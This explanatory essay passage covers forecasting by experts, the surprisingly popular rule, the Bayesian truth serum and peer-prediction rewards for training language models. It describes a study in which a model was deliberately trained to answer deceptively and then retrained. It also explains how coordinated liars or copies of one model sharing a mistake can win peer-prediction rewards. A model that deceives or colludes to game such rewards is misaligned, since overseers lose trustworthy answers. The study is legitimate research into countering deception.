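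These lawyers were predicting their own cases, which could have biased them. In experiments from the 1990s, students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute tended to overestimate the strength of that side's case. A neutral panel grading memos might therefore do better. But the model in Belitz, Engert and Michl's *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* implies that lawyers' estimates of a court's decision will vary widely and depend strongly on how each lawyer would decide the case.

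Political experts have a poor record too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts. The experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. In later forecasting tournaments, however, some people consistently outperformed others, and training improved accuracy. A developer could therefore give more weight to experts with good records, as Cooke's method does.

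Models may already forecast some events better than most experts. According to Thinking Machines, Mantic's system beat the combined community forecast and most professional forecasters in a major tournament in autumn 2025, before Mantic had trained a model specifically for forecasting.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Some factual questions never resolve, such as what a judge would have decided in a case that settled. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people to give their own answer and predict the share of others who will give each answer. The *surprisingly popular* rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

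Suppose 100 lawyers consider whether the supplier's claim from 2019 came too late. Sixty say it did and expect 90% of lawyers to agree. The other 40 say the claim was in time because they know about the agreement that paused the time limit, but they expect 75% to overlook it.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | 60% | 84% |
| In time | 40% | 16% |

A majority vote picks the wrong answer. The surprisingly popular answer is "in time", which is right.

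The rule works here because the informed lawyers can predict the common mistake, while the others don't know they are missing anything. Suppose 90% of lawyers would say "too late" if the claim were late, and 60% would if it were in time. Lawyers who know these figures but aren't sure which case applies will predict a share between 60% and 90%. If the claim was in time, the actual share saying "too late" will be 60%, below their predictions.

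Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote, which in effect counts shared knowledge once for each person. For example, the art professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, so the majority recognised that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000 only 10% of the time, even though each professional had about a 30% chance of doing so.

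The developer can also turn the votes into a reward. A related method, the *Bayesian truth serum*, scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the example, "in time" scores ln(0.40/0.16), or about 0.92, and "too late" scores about −0.34. The developer could ask the panel once, then use these scores for every memo that takes either position.

The rule assumes that people answer honestly, form their views independently and have similar ideas about how others would vote in each case. It also assumes that the evidence favours the correct answer. If the 40 lawyers had all heard a false rumour about the agreement, and knew that few others had heard it, the rule would still pick their answer. People can also manipulate the rule. If 27 of the 60 lawyers who said "too late" falsely predicted that nobody would agree with them, the average prediction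 would fall just below 60% and "too late" would win. The truth serum also rewards accurate predictions, so this lie would lower their scores.

### Peer prediction as a training reward

*Peer prediction* extends the idea to long answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward an answer for helping a third model predict what others will write. In a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrated the principle with a puzzle about how many times a small circle turns as it rolls around one three times as wide. Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows the answer can guess that others will say three, while people who say three are unlikely to expect anyone to say four.

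The reward for answer A_s is the sum, over the other answers A_t, of

$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

where P is the probability that the third model, called the expert, assigns to A_t with or without seeing A_s. An answer that raises this probability from 20% to 60% earns ln 3, or about 1.1. An answer that tells the expert nothing earns zero.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with rewards from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a conventional judge with 7 billion parameters. The researchers checked the results against known answers, which they did not use in the reward.

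The experiment showed that the method can undo deliberate lying, but not that it can improve honest judgement, since training had little effect on ordinary models that nobody had taught to deceive. The size of the expert also mattered: with a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones.

The theory assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied group can make up for moderate differences in these beliefs, but the results were weakest in subjects where people are likely to disagree. The correlation between a model's average reward and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.33 across subjects outside science and technology, and only 0.02 in the humanities.

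The guarantee also covers only the case where one participant lies and the others are honest. In a test with four participants, the liars earned more than the honest ones once at least two were lying, though a smaller expert resisted this better. Copies of one model can be rewarded for a shared mistake without colluding. If they all overlook the same agreement, each copy's memo will help the expert predict the others, so every copy will earn a reward.

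### The odds and the aim

One verdict in the company's lawsuit would hardly show whether its chance of losing was 20% or 35%. Telling those estimates apart with the same error rates as before would take about 63 similar cases. With enough such cases, outcomes could show which litigators estimate the odds better, and the model could learn from those litigators.

Peer prediction can't show whether the company should take the risk. Suppose the three litigators who favour settling expect 80% of their colleagues to agree, and the two who favour trial expect 50% to favour settling. The average prediction is that 68% will favour settling, but 60% do. Trial is therefore surprisingly popular, but only because the cautious lawyers overestimated how many colleagues shared their caution.

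Outcomes also don't determine what the aim should be. A company that opens a branch in Brazil may lose money for three years but make a large profit over ten. A reward based on the first year's accounts would teach the model to advise against opening the branch, though owners who need cash soon might prefer that advice.

The same is true of the small lung clot, even with perfect data. Suppose a finished trial shows that treating 100 patients prevents three clots and causes two serious bleeds. If a clot counts as one point of harm and a bleed as b points, the reward for treating them is 3 − 2b, which is positive only when b is below 1.5. A patient who has already had a dangerous bleed might set b at 3, while another might set it at 1. The developer can score the model's forecasts of clots and bleeds against what happens, and reward it for asking the patient how bad a bleed would be compared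 with a clot.
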